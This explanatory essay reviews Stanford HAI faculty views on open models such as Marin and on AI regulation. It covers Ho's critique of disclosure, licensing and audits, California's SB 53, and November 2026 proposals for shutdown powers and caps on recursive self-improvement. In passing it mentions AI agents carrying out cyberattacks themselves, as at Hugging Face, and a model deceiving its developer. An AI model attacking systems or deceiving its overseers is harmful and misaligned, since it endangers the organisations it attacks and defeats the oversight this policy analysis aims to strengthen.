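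Landay has committed HAI to a stricter standard, the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework. To meet it, a developer must release the model's weights, code and tools, and either the training data or a description of the data thorough enough to audit. Without these, he argues, researchers cannot study how the data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly it represents different groups. He also fears that a few companies will control who can use AI and at what price. He thinks universities should build leading models themselves, because they can work on longer timelines than companies and on questions that will never make money.

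Landay's case is stronger on science and the concentration of power than on misuse. Access to training data helps honest researchers audit a model, but it does not stop anyone from removing the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2023 that hostile actors could use published data and code to train a similar model without the original weights, although most could not afford to do this for a frontier model. Landay did not say whether HAI would hold back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

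The other professors' remarks on openness are narrower. Altman was talking about academic research when he welcomed DeepSeek's model, and Manning began advocating open-source software well before people worried about models helping with cyberattacks. Bernstein has been selective about access in his own work on simulated people.

### Marin

Liang's main project in this area is Marin, which he and the engineer David Hall created at Stanford in 2024. It publishes its models' weights, training data recipes and code, along with copies of each model saved during training. Outsiders can also watch training runs live. The nonprofit Open Athena now employs all the engineers who work on Marin full time, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

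Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the computing power. Before training finished, the team published a prediction of how well the model would perform, based on training runs 300 times smaller. Outsiders can therefore check how well the team understands what it is building, which they can rarely do with a commercial model.

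Dial (2026) reports in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* that the model finished pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from large amounts of text, on 5 November 2026. Post-training, which then turns such a model into a useful assistant, is harder to do in the open because little good data for it is public. Marin's first major attempt at post-training was a smaller model called Snowball, released in October. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Snowball nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

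Snowball probably adds very little risk, since people who want to misuse an open model can already download better ones. It also gives researchers a complete record of how its developers made it, which those better models lack. The decision to release a model openly would be much harder if Marin caught up with the frontier, as Landay hopes universities will. A full release would then give everyone abilities that no other downloadable model had.

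## What regulation and oversight they support

Among HAI's leaders, Daniel E. Ho has published the most detailed analysis of AI regulation, and Rob Reich has been most directly involved in a government's plans for it. Ho doubts that the most popular proposals would work as written. He would start with incident reporting and supervised outside audits. Reich advised California on a November 2026 report that proposes much stronger powers, including the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

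### Ho's doubts about four popular tools

Ho set out his doubts in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law review article he wrote with ten co-authors, including Percy Liang. For any proposed rule, they ask whether obeying it would reduce the harm in question at a reasonable cost, and whether companies and agencies can do what it requires.

A rule can also serve one goal at the expense of another. For example, federal privacy law limits the data agencies may collect about people. When the White House told agencies to check their programs for racial disparities, 21 of 25 reported problems with data.

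The article opens with a warning against panic. Around 2010, many people feared that synthetic biology would let amateurs make pathogens at home, but those fears did not come true. The comparison is weaker now than when Ho and his co-authors made it, because amateur biologists still had to do difficult laboratory work, whereas AI agents can carry out much of a cyberattack themselves, as they did at Hugging Face.

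Disclosure, the lightest of the four tools, requires companies to tell the public how they built an AI system or how well it performs. Customers could then choose better products, and lawmakers could see which problems need attention. But some of this information does not exist, because developers cannot reliably predict the effects of a new system and researchers disagree about how to explain a model's decisions. The public also cannot check much of what companies report. The article compares this with nutrition labels. In 1994 a federal watchdog concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 of them would depend largely on the food industry.

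The federal government has struggled to disclose even its own uses of AI. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish lists of these uses, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection initially left out its facial recognition system. Guha and colleagues think disclosure works best when people can understand the information, check it and act on it. They favor disclosing test results over details of training data, because researchers still know little about how particular data changes a model's behavior.

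Registration lets the government know which powerful models exist and who made them. Deciding which models to include is difficult. There is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk, so many proposals use a model's size or the computing power used to train it. But smaller models keep catching up with larger ones, and users can make a model more capable after its release.

Companies can also design their products to fall just below a threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia made slower ones that it could still sell there. A very broad rule would cover more models than an agency could check, since Hugging Face already hosted more than 120,000 when the article came out. Enforcement may be weak too. In one sample of clinical trials, almost 55% broke federal reporting rules, and officials avoided punishing anyone.

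Under a licensing system, a company needs government permission before it develops or releases certain models. Supporters want to ensure a minimum level of safety before a product reaches the public, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with vaccines. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for AI licensing in May 2023. That November, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) published *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same research. They objected that a licensing agency and its safety standards would take months or years to set up. They also argued that small developers and safety researchers would find the process hardest to afford, which could leave a few rich companies in control of the market.

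The brief also questions the motives of companies that ask for licensing, since licenses can keep out competitors. It cites estimates that occupational licensing can raise prices without improving quality. That evidence may not apply to AI, where a single unsafe product could harm many people who never bought it.

Audits check whether a system meets a law or standard, and could expose false safety claims. They work only if the auditor has a clear standard to apply and no reason to please the company. Ho and his co-authors fear that auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees would approve systems without properly checking them.

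### What Ho would do first

Ho's main alternative is adverse-event reporting. Companies would have to report certain harmful or dangerous behavior by their models, and other people could report problems voluntarily. One agency would collect the reports and pass each to the responsible regulator, such as the FDA for a misdiagnosis by medical software. If no regulator covered the problem, the government would have found a gap in the law. A simple register of models would help officials see when several reports concern the same model.

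Reporting costs little and does not require anyone to predict every danger in advance, but regulators may learn about a danger only after it has hurt someone. The brief partly addresses this by including dangerous behavior that has not yet caused harm, such as a model designing a pathogen. Reporting still depends on someone noticing the behavior, so it would do little about a model that deceives its developer.

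Ho and his co-authors also want the government to oversee private auditors, just as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the firms that audit listed companies. Officials could then verify companies' claims without testing every model themselves. They would rather give existing agencies more authority than create a single AI regulator. At least eight federal agencies already regulate some use of AI, and a new one would have to take over their powers or coordinate with them all.

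Regulation and oversight depend on having people in government who understand the technology. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into public service in 2022. The article suggests a central office of AI policy experts in the executive branch and better recruitment and training. One inspiration is the Office of Technology Assessment, which delivered more than 750 reports to Congress before it closed in 1995. The article acknowledges that other agencies might ignore such an office, or resent it if they had to consult it.

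Ho does not want caution about regulation to stop agencies from using AI. In May 2023 he testified to a Senate committee about AI in government, and an article arguing that AI could make agencies more efficient cites his testimony. On 11 November 2026, Stanford HAI published a brief he co-wrote about how agencies can evaluate AI tools in high-stakes public services.

### The 2025 California report and SB 53

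California's current rules grew out of a failed bill, SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to write safety protocols before training, assess risks, build in a way to shut models down and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He asked a group of experts what to do instead.

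Fei-Fei Li, then HAI's co-director, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a co-author of Ho's article. Li had opposed SB 1047 in a *Fortune* column, partly because she thought its shutdown requirement would discourage open-source developers. Ho and Liang helped write the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published on 17 June 2025.

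The group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies disclose more about their safety work and outsiders check it. It did not endorse a particular bill. Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy* summarizes the main proposals. Developers might publish the results of their safety tests and any evidence of misuse. Outside experts would test frontier models, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. The state could also keep a public register of AI incidents, like those for aviation and drugs. The register closely matches Ho's earlier proposal, but the report had many authors and he may not have agreed with all of it.

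SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, turned some of this advice into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessment results. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat.

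SB 53 is much stronger on trust than on verification. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. They also raised the minimum revenue for a company to count as a large developer. The law identifies frontier models by the computing power used to train them, the kind of threshold that Ho's article criticized.

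In September 2026, Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a UC Berkeley professor, sent the California Department of Technology recommendations on implementing the law's transparency requirements.

### Reich and the November 2026 proposals

After the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents, Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. These included the shutdown mechanism, often called a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). Five days later Newsom named Reich to a group of four experts advising on the order, alongside Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study and Jason Goldman, a former White House official. Ideas already under consideration included placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

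Reich's statements are more general than the proposals that followed. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), he argued that AI can deliver its benefits only if people have reason to trust it, and called for "robust frameworks of independent assessment and oversight". In October he told Pinney that states can be "laboratories of democracy" by trying different policies. He described security as "one of the oldest and most important purposes of government".

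California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* on 18 November. The governor's account, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), says the state's Government Operations Agency developed it after consulting the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) credits the panel with drawing up the recommendations, but the governor's account is probably more precise about who wrote what. Reich clearly contributed but does not appear to have said publicly which proposals he supports.

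The report would go well beyond current law:

| Subject | Law by November 2026 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside testing | SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
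| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The 15-day limit falls to 48 hours, and companies report more kinds of incident |
| Emergency shutdown | No specific state power under SB 53 | Large developers prove they can shut a model down, and the state can order them to do it |
| AI that designs AI | No cap under SB 53 | The state can cap recursive self-improvement, and developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development |

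SB 813 passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. The proposals in the right-hand column have no legal force until legislators act, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He specifically supported incident reporting and shutdown authority, so the cap on self-improvement may be harder to pass.

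### How the proposals fare on Ho's tests

Ho does not appear to have commented publicly on the November report. His co-author Cuéllar is now chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, which the rules would cover. Speaking for the company, he said the report was encouraging on independent evaluation.

The report's best answer to Ho's article is its proposal on auditors. The state would license them and could revoke the license of any that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider choosing which auditor evaluates each company, so that auditors would not have to compete to please their customers. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The proposed oversight of auditors is close to the supervision Ho recommended in 2023.

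Faster incident reporting also fits his recommendations. A 48-hour deadline could help officials warn other companies during an attack. The first reports would often be incomplete, so the state would need staff to follow up. The clinical trials example suggests that a strict deadline achieves little without enforcement.

The baseline standards face a more serious problem because auditors need something definite to test against, and according to Ho's article, there is no agreed measure of catastrophic risk. California would refer to national and international standards, which could reduce conflicting demands on companies but would not establish how to measure that risk. Whether the plan can work therefore depends partly on better measurement, which Reich emphasizes. Applying standards to every AI developer could also overwhelm the state, unless it required much less of small ones.

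Emergency shutdown is easier to define. A company can stop running a model on its own servers, and the proposed tests would show whether it can do so quickly. Officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. They would need enough expertise to recognize a real emergency, since a mistaken order could cut off hospitals and businesses that depend on the model. An order would also do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

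The cap on recursive self-improvement would be the hardest to enforce. If it applied only where humans had no input, as the definition from the governor's office suggests, a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each step. A broader rule against using AI to design AI could catch programmers who use AI to write ordinary code. Requiring companies to disclose the computing power they use for automated research would give officials something to measure, but companies could reclassify the work, much as Nvidia redesigned its chips. Disclosure is still a sensible first step, because regulators cannot set a reasonable limit until they know how much of this research companies have automated.

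Ho's preference for waiting until governments know more also has a drawback. His article appeared before AI agents had broken into companies' systems on their own. If the next incident could be much worse, building a shutdown system early may be worthwhile even if some of the effort is wasted. The case for acting early is weaker for detailed standards that nobody yet knows how to test.

### The Ethics and Society Review

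Bernstein's main contribution to oversight is inside Stanford. University ethics boards traditionally protect a study's participants but don't consider most of the harm its results could do to everyone else. Bernstein helped create the Ethics and Society Review to fill that gap, with colleagues including the political scientist Margaret Levi, the bioethicist David Magnus and the philosopher Debra Satz.

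Applicants for an HAI grant write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and to particular groups, and explain how they will reduce those risks. HAI judges the proposals on their research merits and sends the ones it wants to fund to a panel of professors from different fields. The panel asks questions and suggests changes, sometimes over several rounds, before HAI releases the money.

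In 2021, when the panel had reviewed 41 proposals, Bernstein and his colleagues published an evaluation of its first year. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people a project would affect, malicious uses of the research, and data that represented some groups poorly. In a small survey, 58% of researchers felt the review had influenced their design, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. The evaluation relied on what researchers said about their projects, so it cannot show how much harm the review prevented.

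The review has an advantage over many of the rules that Ho criticizes, because HAI can withhold money without a new law or agency. It also requires researchers to identify risks while they can still easily change their plans. But they may not be able to foresee those risks, and the review does not apply to companies that pay for their own research.

### Altman and Manning

Manning supports regulation in general terms. In 2023 he compared AI with cars and planes but did not say which rules he wanted. The comparison with planes could justify strong rules, since aircraft makers need government certification before they can sell a new model.

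Russ Altman studies drugs, which face some of the strictest premarket testing of any product, but he does not seem to have said whether AI models should face similar testing. In October 2026, 16 Stanford scholars, including the radiologist Curtis Langlotz but not Altman, advised the FDA on regulating medical devices that use generative AI. Neither Altman nor Manning appears to have publicly taken a side on SB 1047.
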